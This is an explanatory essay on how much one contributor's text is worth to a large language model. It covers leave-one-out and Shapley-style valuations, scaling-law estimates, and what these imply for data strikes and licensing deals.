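# Why one contributor's data is worth almost nothing to a large model, and what that means for withholding it

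## What it means to ask what one person's data is worth

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from an enormous amount of text that people have written. Data valuation is the study of how much particular parts of that text, or particular people's contributions, matter to the finished model. The answer affects whether writers can expect payment from AI developers, and whether people who object to how a company builds its models can change anything by withholding their writing.

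In a September 2024 interview with the technology site The Verge, *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed people whose work goes into AI models without payment. The site's news story on the interview, *Mark Zuckerberg* (Robertson), quoted his opinion that "individual creators or publishers tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He said Meta would probably make some partnerships for content that was really important, but if others demanded that Meta leave their work out, it would do so and the outcome would not change much.

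This is a factual claim that an experiment could in principle settle. *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value to AI?*, a post on the newsletter Data Leverage, proposes training a model without one person's work and checking which questions it then gets wrong. The post accepts the claim for the typical individual but objects that creators who bargain together are in a different position. Testing the claim first requires a clearer account of what a model takes from text and what "value" means.

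### How a model learns from text

A developer starts by assembling a training set, the text from which the model will learn. Much of it usually comes from the web. The most common starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of over 300 billion web pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers filter this material, remove duplicates and add other sources such as computer code and scientific papers. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

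In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it predicted the actual next token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it gave "Paris" a probability of only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) states that the higher the predicted probability of the actual token, the smaller the loss. Loss is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm, and the figure developers quote is an average over many tokens.

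After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. One author's sentences therefore contribute to an average along with a great many other people's, and do not go into the model as a separate item that someone could later remove.

Post-training is the later and smaller stage, when developers shape how the model behaves, such as how it follows instructions or when it answers "I don't know". *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of both stages for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. In post-training, the model carried out tasks that involved, for example, a search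 engine or a simulated user. A verifier scored the results, and the team updated the model to favour successful behaviour. A final round of training on demonstrations filled the remaining gaps.

A given amount of text is a much larger fraction of the post-training data than of the pretraining data, because post-training uses far fewer tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, and SmolLM3 had 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. In both cases, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. These proportions don't measure how much each stage matters, since the two stages do different work. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) cites evidence that a model acquires many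 of its capabilities in pretraining, while common post-training methods mainly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try.

### Four meanings of "worth"

Suppose fifty neighbours each bring a dish to a shared supper, and the guests would together have paid $1,000 for the same meal in a restaurant. If one neighbour stays at home with a bowl of rice salad, the others have slightly less choice, and the supper loses perhaps $1 of its value. That dollar is the marginal value of the rice salad, while an equal share of the total is $20. If all ten people who promised desserts stay away, there is no dessert at all, and the loss might be $250, although each dessert alone had a marginal value of about $1. The host might also pay a bakery $60 for a cake because it is somebody's birthday.

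All these numbers can be right at once. The fifty marginal values add up to only $50 because the dishes can stand in for one another, so losing any one of them matters little when the other forty-nine remain.

The same quantities exist for a training set. Let D be the full set, n the number of contributors, and V(S) the utility of the model that results from training on some data S. Utility is a number saying how good the model is, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) or minus its loss. Then:

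- the marginal value of contributor i, measured against everyone else, is V(D) − V(D without i);
- an equal share is (V(D) − V(nothing)) / n, where V(nothing) is the utility of an untrained model;
- the value of a group G is V(D) − V(D without G).

There is no such formula for the price, which depends on what the buyer wants the material for, what else the buyer could use, and whether the seller can refuse. Meta's deals since 2024 illustrate this. *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) reports that a month after the interview, Meta agreed to use the news agency's content so that its chatbot could answer questions about current events. By November 2026, Meta had signed seven more publishers in a single month, then News Corp, and then the magazine group Condé Nast, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta signs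 multi-year AI deal with News Corp* puts the News Corp contract at up to $50 million a year, and an earlier one between News Corp and OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years.

These payments are weak evidence for or against Zuckerberg's view, and he had predicted some partnerships. The Reuters deal was for live answers, and the News Corp deal covers current articles for Meta's products as well as archives for training, so the sums don't measure what the archives alone add to a model. They are also prices for large bodies of work from sellers with lawyers. Even so, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that publishers may have little bargaining power if the industry can do without licences, and that better valuation methods would not by themselves correct the imbalance.

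A low marginal value also doesn't settle what a fair payment would be. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025) point out in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* that if marginal value directly set the payout, contributors with a marginal value close to zero would receive nothing, even though somebody had to collect and assess their data.

Zuckerberg was talking about marginal value when he said that leaving out objectors' work would not change the outcome much. His statement that Meta pays for content only when it is valuable to people was closer to a claim about price. Someone could accept everything he said about individuals and still think that writers as a whole are indispensable, because the value of a large group is a separate matter.

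### What every figure depends on

Even after we choose one of these meanings, a piece of data has no universal value, as Ghorbani and Zou (2019) stress in *What is your data worth?*, an early paper on valuing training data. Its value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. A patient's record might be very useful for training a model to predict whether people will develop heart disease, but much less useful for training one to predict the age at which it starts.

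The value of the same data can change greatly with the choice of utility. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a collection of Pashto text in which PDF books make up 0.6% of the documents but contain 2.2 million distinct word forms found in no other source, 35% of the collection's vocabulary. Someone who cares about rare words will rank these books much higher than someone who counts documents. According to *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), the ranking of a model's training examples can also shift when a developer's priorities move between helpfulness and harmlessness, and there may be no principled way to choose between rankings when several measures are equally valid. A contributor's text that doesn't improve a model's score on a mathematics benchmark could still affect how the model writes about a subject such as disability.

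The value of one person's data also depends on what other data remains in the training set. If the other forty-nine neighbours had stayed at home, the rice salad would have been the entire supper. Similarly, a contributor's marginal value may be tiny against a full training set and considerably larger once many others have left. Any single figure for "the value of my data" therefore depends on an assumption about what everybody else does.

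The value of data can also depend on the unit an analyst removes, whether a document, a person, a website or a whole profession. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as single units, using Shapley values, a way of averaging marginal values. One centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, meaning that its data made the prediction worse. They suspected that this was because age, the strongest predictor in the general population, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients there. With writing, it is hard to remove one person's data, because taking out everything on a novelist's own website leaves reviews, quotations and pirated copies elsewhere.

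### A training set with 100 million contributors

Suppose a model's pretraining set holds 15 trillion tokens and 100 million people contributed equally, or 150,000 tokens each. The total is realistic, since the largest K2-Horizon model used almost exactly that many. In English, 150,000 tokens is roughly the length of a long novel. It is also about 170 web pages, because the 7.75 billion web documents that *K2-Horizon* describes average about 870 tokens each.

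A novel's worth of text is a lot for one person to write, but it is only one part in 100 million of the training set. K2-Horizon's pretraining used sequences of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, one contributor's text would fill eighteen of almost two billion sequences. A profession with a million such contributors would account for 1% of the set. If a developer valued the entire set at $10 billion (an invented figure), an equal share would be $100, but the marginal value of one person's text could still be close to nothing.

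The example simplifies in two ways. It treats all the text as the work of human contributors, but about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data were synthetic, most of them generated by other models. It also treats everyone as contributing the same amount, which is never true of real contributors. In the web-page portion of *RefinedGAW*, a collection of German academic websites, 37 hosts supply half of all tokens. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that one host supplies 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents.

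How unevenly a corpus draws on its sources depends heavily on who assembled it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common domain in C4, a widely used web corpus, accounted for less than 0.05% of it, while the preprint server arXiv supplied more than 12% of the documents in another corpus, RedPajama. Most websites are blogs or belong to organisations or individuals, but *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that news sites, forums and encyclopedias are heavily overrepresented among the largest sources.

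These counts are by website, so they do not show how unequal individual people's contributions are. A blogging platform may count as one very large contributor but contain the work of millions of small ones. For withholding, however, the website is often the unit that matters, because its operator can block a developer's crawler for every author, whether or not they agree.

### Data strikes and data leverage

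The idea of people using their data to put pressure on technology companies predates current chatbots. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard vocabulary. Data leverage is the power people have over an organisation because its technologies depend on data that humans generate. A group exerts it by harming those technologies, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either. One way to do this is a data strike, in which people withhold or delete data so that the organisation has less for training and running its systems.

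Withholding means not supplying new data, and anyone can do it by leaving a platform or using privacy tools. Deletion applies to data a company already holds, and it is harder to make effective because removing a text from the company's servers doesn't change a model already trained on it. Vincent and colleagues note that deletion works only as far as regulators can make companies retrain or delete models. They cite one American precedent from 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

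A small strike of either kind is likely to have little effect when the marginal value of data is low. Machine-learning systems generally show diminishing returns, meaning that each addition of data improves them less than the one before, so a small strike removes only the least useful additions. Vincent and colleagues conclude that such a strike may not matter to a company with billions of users, although a strike by a large group could have a huge effect. In the running example, a thousand people who withhold everything they have written remove one part in 100,000 of the training set.

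What a person gives up by taking part in a data strike does not shrink in the same proportion. A blogger who takes a site offline loses readers, and someone who stops giving a service data often gets worse results from it. Each potential striker compares that sacrifice with the marginal value of their own data, while the developer, if it responds at all, responds to the value of the group's data. An organiser therefore needs to know how fast the developer's loss grows as more people leave. Vincent and colleagues suggest estimating this from research on how performance changes with the amount of training data, and using it to set a recruitment target before the strike begins.

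## Leave-one-out and Shapley values when contributors are many

Contributor i's leave-one-out value is V(D) − V(D without i), the marginal value of their data given everyone else's. A developer could find it by training the model twice, once on all the data and once without that person's text. It is the right number for a lone objector because it measures how much worse the model becomes if only that person leaves.

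Leave-one-out gives strange results when contributors can replace one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe come to carry a sofa upstairs, which takes at least two people. The utility is 1 if the sofa gets upstairs and 0 if it doesn't. If Ana goes home, Ben and Chloe still carry the sofa, so Ana's leave-one-out value is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of Ben and of Chloe, so all three values are zero, even though the sofa wouldn't get upstairs if all three went home.

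If two websites carry the same article, removing one copy leaves the model with the other, so each copy has a leave-one-out value close to zero. One of ten thousand similar explanations of photosynthesis also has a value close to zero, because the others contain almost all of the same information.

Leave-one-out values are also hard to measure, because training is partly random and two models trained on identical data will differ slightly. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated these values for 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, so one run's ranking was practically useless for predicting another's. A developer who removed one person's text and retrained a model once would probably also struggle to tell the effect from chance.

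### Averaging over every order of arrival

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation, takes account of groups of every size. If the contributors arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the resulting change in utility. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of arrival.

The three friends can arrive in six orders. Whoever comes first can't move the sofa alone and gets no credit. The second arrival makes the job possible and gets a credit of 1, and the third adds nothing. Each friend arrives second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or 1/3.

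For n contributors, the formula is:

φ(i) = (1/n) × the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of people in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size among the other n − 1 contributors. Dividing by C(n − 1, |S|) averages the contributor's marginal value over all groups of the same size, and the factor 1/n then averages over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1. Ana's average marginal value is 0 when nobody else is there, 1 when one friend is there and 0 when both are, so her Shapley value is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

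Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Null player:** a contributor who never changes the utility of any group has a value of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two contributors who would make the same difference to every group have the same value.
- **Linearity:** if the utility is the sum of two scores, a contributor's value is the sum of the values for each score.
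- **Efficiency:** the values of all contributors add up to V(D) − V(nothing), the whole gain from training.

Shapley values satisfy efficiency because, in any one order of arrival, each person's credit starts at the utility where the previous person's ended. The credits therefore add up to the total gain, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Leave-one-out values need not add up to the total gain, because each one compares the full set with a different smaller set. They sum to 0 for the three friends. If moving the sofa took all three friends, each leave-one-out value would be 1, and they would sum to 3 even though the total gain is 1.

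Leave-one-out meets all of Ghorbani and Zou's stated conditions for a fair valuation, which correspond to the first three axioms, although they rejected it for failing them. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) later classified both leave-one-out and the Shapley value as semivalues, a family of valuations that satisfy the first three axioms. The only axiom that leave-one-out fails is therefore efficiency.

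If the 100 million contributors in the running example were fully interchangeable, symmetry and efficiency alone would give each of them an equal Shapley value, the $100 calculated earlier. That value does not measure the damage one person could do by leaving. Ghorbani and Zou also did not propose paying people exactly their Shapley values.

### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

The exact Shapley formula requires the utility of every possible group, and each utility requires training a model. Three people can form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 people can form about a million. Ghorbani and Zou proposed using Shapley values for training data at about the same time as Jia, Dao and colleagues did in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), and both teams had to develop approximations.

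Ghorbani and Zou call their approach Data Shapley. Its main algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Add their data one contributor at a time, retrain the model after each addition, and record the change in utility.
3. Once the utility comes within a chosen tolerance of the utility of the full set, stop training and credit everyone later in the order with zero.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each contributor's credits.

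The third step rests on two observations. First, a developer measures utility on a limited number of test examples, so the score is uncertain. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance according to how much the score varies when they resample those examples. Second, because of diminishing returns, the changes in score eventually become smaller than this uncertainty, and measuring them isn't worth retraining a model thousands of times.

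Shapley values did well at finding bad data in small sets. In one test, Ghorbani and Zou gave wrong labels to 600 of 3,000 training examples for a spam filter, then inspected the examples from the lowest Shapley value upwards. The wrong labels turned up early, as they did in two similar tests with images. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for one of the three models, but for the other two they did about as well as random inspection.

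With 100 million contributors, most of the credits would be zeros. If the model's score came within the tolerance after 10 million arrivals, a given contributor would arrive too late to receive any credit in nine orders out of ten. Tian, Fan and colleagues point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) that the error from stopping early can be as large as the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points may be acceptable for a set of 1,000 examples, but it is useless for measuring a value of a millionth of a point.

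Analysts can reduce the work by treating groups of contributors as units. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps the members of one group separate and counts each of the other groups as a single participant. With 100 million people in 10,000 groups of 10,000, this would leave about 20,000 participants, still far too many for an exact calculation. Other methods, such as In-Run Data Shapley, avoid retraining by estimating values during a single training run.

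### Giving some group sizes more weight

Shapley values give every group size the same weight. Kwon and Zou argue that equal weights are unnecessary for ranking data, because the values need to add up to the total (a property called efficiency) only when they are used to divide money or credit. Doubling every value, for example, would break efficiency but leave the ranking unchanged. An analyst who gives up efficiency can choose other weights.

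Beta Shapley usually puts more weight on small groups, where one contributor makes a visible difference. One experiment used sets of 200 examples, 10% of which were deliberately mislabelled. Correct and incorrect examples had clearly different marginal values when added to small groups, but once the groups had more than about 150 members, the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds overlapped in all the datasets shown. Two parameters, α and β, control the weights. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, raising α favours small groups, and raising β brings the result closer to leave-one-out.

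Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf gives equal weight to every group, rather than to every group size. Because far more groups are medium-sized than very small or very large, with 100 million contributors nearly all the weight falls on groups whose size is within about 15,000 of 50 million. A Banzhaf value is therefore close to a contributor's marginal value after a random half of the others have left. Wang and Jia proved that, of all semivalues, it tolerates the most noise in the utility scores before the ranking of two clearly different examples can change. In their experiment, Shapley rankings from five runs had an average correlation of about 0.038, which was barely higher than that of leave-one-out rankings.

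The sofa shows how much depends on the weights:

| Valuation | Weight on no other friend present | Weight on one other | Weight on two others | Value of each friend | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 4/5 |

A friend makes a difference only when exactly one other friend is there, so each valuation gives the friend a value equal to the weight it puts on that case. Choosing a valuation is in effect choosing an assumption about how many other people take part. Someone considering withholding data from a large model usually has a good idea of this number already, because almost everyone else will stay.

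### One contributor among 100 million

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (July 2026), Tamine, Vono and colleagues work out how fast a Shapley value shrinks as the number of contributors grows. They keep one contributor's data fixed and add others, drawn at random from a single population. They represent each dataset by the average of its features, and assume that a model's utility depends smoothly on the average for all its training data.

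A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the feature be the share of text in Welsh, and suppose everyone contributes the same amount of text. Welsh makes up 2% of the population's text, but one contributor writes only in Welsh.

1. **The average moves by about 1/k.** When the contributor joins k others, the average moves towards the contributor's own data by 1/(k + 1) of the gap between them. With 9 others, the Welsh share rises from 2% to 11.8%. With 999 others, it rises only from 2% to about 2.1%.

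2. **The utility changes in proportion.** A small shift in the average changes the utility by the size of the shift times the sensitivity of the utility to it. Tamine and colleagues define a contributor's signal, c, as the gap between the contributor's data and the population average, multiplied by this sensitivity. A large random group resembles the population, so joining k others changes the utility by about c/k. Someone with twice the usual amount of data would have twice the effect.

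3. **The Shapley value averages over k.** With I contributors in total, each group size has a weight of 1/I. The average is therefore c/I times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1), and this sum is close to ln I + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm.

4. **The errors stay small.** The approximations are poor for small groups but improve quickly enough that the errors, added over all sizes, never exceed a fixed limit. After division by I, they contribute at most a constant divided by I.

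The result, for a contributor with an average amount of data, is:

φ ≈ c × (ln I + 0.58) / I

Unless the signal is zero, a contributor's Shapley value is on the order of (log I)/I, where I is the number of contributors. For I = 100 million, ln I is about 18.4 and the sum is about 19.0, so the Shapley value is about 1.9 ten-millionths of the signal.

Suppose the utility is the score on a test with some questions in Welsh, and the Welsh writer's signal is 10 points. The score would rise by 10 points if it kept improving at its initial rate as the mix of languages shifted all the way from the population's to the writer's. The writer's Shapley value would be about 0.0000019 points. Under the same assumptions, the leave-one-out value is c/(I − 1), or about 0.0000001 points.

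The Shapley value is 19 times larger because it includes the orders in which the writer arrives early. Half of the sum in step 3 comes from group sizes below about 7,500 people, which are 0.0075% of the possible sizes. Developers of large models train on data from far more people than that, so this part of the value has little bearing on what a developer would lose if the writer withdrew.

Such a small number would also be extremely difficult to estimate. Tamine and colleagues show that simple random sampling of orders gives a small relative error if the number of samples is much greater than I²/(ln I)². For I = 100 million contributors, that threshold is about 30 trillion samples, each of which requires training two models. Their guarantee assumes the worst case, and sampling did better in their simulation, but the calculation would be infeasible even with far fewer samples.

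The theorem's most serious limit for large language models is that its utility depends on the mix of data but not directly on its volume. If every contributor supplied ten times as much of the same kind of text, the utility would stay the same. But language models improve with more text, and scaling laws describe by how much. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't cover utilities that arise from complex training procedures.

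The signal is also close to zero for a contributor whose writing resembles the population's. The logarithmic term then disappears, leaving a value of at most order 1/I. For others the signal may be negative, because their data moves the mix in an unhelpful direction. Weighted by amount of data, the signals average to zero across the population, because deviations from an average cancel. Without this cancellation the theorem would contradict efficiency. If every contributor's value were positive and of order (log I)/I, the total would keep growing with I, while the gain from training would not.

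Even for someone with a strong signal, the formula may be only roughly right. The natural logarithm grows so slowly that it is only about 18 at 100 million contributors, and the leftover terms could still matter. In simulations by Tamine and colleagues with 50 to 3,500 contributors, two of the three estimation methods approached the formula at about the slow rate the theory predicts.

Under other assumptions, the decline is faster. Kwon and Zou state that when the utility is a log-likelihood, which is closely related to a language model's loss, the marginal value of one example falls in proportion to 1/k² under mild statistical conditions. This is because small changes to a model that already fits the data about as well as it can hardly affect its score. Their experiments used small datasets and simple models, so they don't establish this rate for large language models.

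### Why individual values do not give the effect of a strike

The organiser of a data strike needs to know the group value of the people who leave. If Ana and Ben both go home, the sofa stays downstairs, so the pair has a group value of 1. Their leave-one-out values add up to 0 and their Shapley values to 2/3, so both sums are too low. Efficiency guarantees that Shapley values add up to the actual loss when everyone leaves, but not when only some people do.

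In the running example, a profession with a million of the 100 million interchangeable contributors would have 1% of the total Shapley value. But with diminishing returns, the developer would lose less than 1% of the total gain if only that profession withheld its data. The Shapley value can also understate the loss. If all three friends were needed to lift the sofa, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3, but any one of them could stop the move by leaving, which would be a loss of 1.

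The Shapley values of a group's members don't determine how much a developer loses when the group withdraws, so a better formula for combining them would not help. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three clients supply data for a test on topics A, B and C, each worth a third of the score. In the first case, each client has data on a different topic. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data on A and B, and client 3 has data on C. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. If clients 1 and 3 withdraw, the developer loses two thirds of the score in the first case but only one third in the second, because client 2 still covers A and B.

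Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any list of Shapley values and any two groups, some utilities that fit the list make the first group at least as useful as the second, while others that fit it make the first group less useful. Someone who knows only the Shapley values, and nothing about how the utility behaves, therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss when comparing the groups. The same holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

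An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the whole group as one contributor, since its leave-one-out value is then its group value. Grouping contributors also changes the Shapley values, even when their abilities stay the same. If Ana and Ben agree to act only together, they can move the sofa without Chloe, who can't move it alone. Their joint Shapley value rises from 2/3 to 1, and Chloe's falls to zero.

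### Does Data Shapley beat random choice?

Developers who can train on only part of their data face a similar problem. They often calculate a Shapley value for every example and keep the examples with the highest values. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to compare this method with choosing examples at random. On clean datasets, Shapley selection was sometimes slightly better than an average random choice and sometimes worse. When many examples had wrong labels, it did much better. A wrong label is harmful in almost any group of examples, so individual scores are enough to identify the ones worth removing.

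Tian and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results on clean data. First, two examples can have the same Shapley value but help with different things. They found two examples that both had a value of 0.0036, but their values on individual test questions had a correlation of only 0.176. Second, adding up the scores ignores overlap. If ten near-duplicates all have high values, a developer who picks the highest scores will take all ten, although the last nine add little.

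The NASH method starts by calculating a separate Shapley value for each training example on each test question. On a single question, an example tends to be either consistently helpful or consistently harmful, regardless of the other data. In a check on one dataset, exceptions made up less than 0.2% of the sampled cases even for the example that had the most. NASH then selects examples one at a time, giving less and less credit for further help on questions that the chosen data already covers well.

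Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small prediction tasks and on fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further for a specific task. Ordinary Data Shapley sometimes did worse than random choice. In their general selection tests, NASH did better than both at every selection size. The largest model was Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters, which the team believed matched the largest scale in related work on making Data Shapley efficient. The results therefore give little evidence about selecting trillions of tokens for pretraining.

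A developer choosing data should avoid overlap, but overlap helps the organiser of a strike. In Wang and colleagues' second case, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data on A and B. If both withdraw, the developer loses two thirds of the score, twice as much as if clients 1 and 3 withdraw, although the two pairs have the same total Shapley value. An organiser who can recruit only two people should choose clients 1 and 2, because either could replace the other if only one withdrew.

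## What scaling laws say about one more contributor

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers fit one by training many small models, then use it to predict a large model's loss before training it. The same formula can estimate one contributor's leave-one-out value without retraining, as long as that person's text is about as useful as everyone else's.

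### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then tested their conclusions on a larger model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its name. One form of it is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

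Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training tokens, rather than the training set itself. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to the results. Each term has its own meaning:

- **E** is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is", so even a perfect model would have some loss.
- **A/N^a** is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
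- **B/D^b** is the extra loss that comes from learning on a limited amount of text. Only this data term changes if a contributor withdraws and the developer trains a model of the same size on the remaining text.

The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, trained on the 15 trillion tokens of the running example, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.084 nats, for a total of about 1.86. Unlimited further text would lower that total by only 0.084 nats.

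### One contributor's effect on the loss

The derivative of L with respect to D shows how fast the loss changes as the amount of text changes:

dL/dD = −bB/D^(b+1)

The minus sign means that more text lowers the loss. If a contributor removes d tokens, the loss rises by about d times the size of this slope, which rearranges to:

increase in loss ≈ b × (d/D) × (B/D^b)

One contributor's effect on the loss is therefore the exponent times that person's share of the tokens times the data term. In the running example, this is 0.28 × 1/100,000,000 × 0.084, or about 2.4 ten-billionths of a nat. Because the slope has D^1.28 in its denominator, the same novel's worth of text would have about one-nineteenth the effect in a training set ten times as large.

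The derivative is accurate only for small changes. If a share f of the text disappears, the loss rises by (B/D^b) × [(1 − f)^(−b) − 1]. With the 2022 constants, losing half the text raises the loss by about 0.018 nats.

### How much the answer depends on the constants

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting procedure had also stopped too early. The refit gives B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658, which lowers the data term at 15 trillion tokens from 0.084 to 0.032 nats and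 halves one contributor's effect.

A newer law comes from a team at Meta. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that the Chinchilla formula treats model size and data as independent, so that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Their measurements showed that larger models generally gain more from it. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

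L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla law. On the Meta team's grid of 134 training runs, the best value of k was about 0.31. The new formula then predicted the loss of three larger runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025), an earlier alternative, lets the data exponent vary with model size, but it needs nine constants and was less accurate in most of the team's tests.

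The table applies four sets of constants to the running example, assuming the developer doesn't replace the missing text. All figures are increases in loss, in nats.

| Text withheld | 2022 constants | Epoch AI refit (2024) | Meta's fit of the Chinchilla formula (2026) | Meta's new formula (2026), 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor | 0.00000000024 | 0.00000000012 | 0.00000000018 | 0.00000000034 |
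| 1% | 0.00024 | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.0019 | 0.0037 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.13 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the teams trained on different text, and Meta's constants are available only to two digits. Still, the estimates for one contributor agree to within a factor of three.

When a small group withdraws, the damage to the model is almost exactly proportional to the group's size, so a million contributors do about a million times as much damage as one. Larger groups do more than proportional damage. With the 2022 constants, losing half the contributors does about 1.5 times as much damage as the sum of their 50 million individual marginal values, and losing 90% does 3.6 times as much as the corresponding sum. After 90% leave, each remaining contributor's text is worth 19 times what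 it was at the start, which also raises the price a developer might pay a defector.

All four columns extrapolate a long way. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount in the 2022 experiments and nearly 50 times the largest in Meta's grid. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the small and large runs widens. *Meta Models* (2026) tested the formula on Delphi, an open series of training runs, and found an average error of 0.149 nats on the largest ones, which is more than the entire data term in the running example.

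Better forecasts are possible when the runs follow a single recipe. The Delphi team's forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats on the same runs, and the Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the models, puts its error on the largest run at under 0.2%. But a contributor's value depends on the slope of the curve, which an accurate forecast of the loss at one point does not determine. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs and found that fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted a developer would need to reach a given loss.

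The table is therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, but the conclusion about a single contributor would hold even if the estimate were far off. The estimate from the 2022 constants would have to be too low by a factor of more than 4,000 for one person's text to lower the loss by even a millionth of a nat.

### Twenty-four cents or a hundred dollars

In the running example, a developer valued the whole training set at $10 billion, so an equal share was $100. To express the marginal value in dollars too, suppose every nat of loss reduction is worth the same amount.

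An untrained model that gives each of 128,000 possible tokens the same probability has a loss of ln(128,000), or about 11.8 nats. Training lowers this to 1.86, a reduction of 9.9 nats, so each nat is worth about $1 billion. One contributor's 2.4 ten-billionths of a nat is then worth about 24 cents. The other three sets of constants, in the order of the table, give 12, 18 and 34 cents.

An equal share is over 400 times the marginal value because most of the reduction in loss comes from the first part of the text. According to the 2022 formula, training on just 1% of the text would achieve about 98% of that reduction.

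The assumption that every nat has the same value is convenient but hard to believe. It implies that a developer who lost 90% of its text would lose only about $77 million of the $10 billion. There are at least three reasons to doubt the assumption.

First, usefulness doesn't rise evenly as loss falls. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examined a test of school mathematics problems, on which accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as prediction improves. It notes that near the steepest part of the curve, a small change in prediction quality can raise or lower accuracy a lot. Even so, if accuracy changed by a percentage point for every thousandth of a nat, one contributor would move it by about 0.0000002 points.

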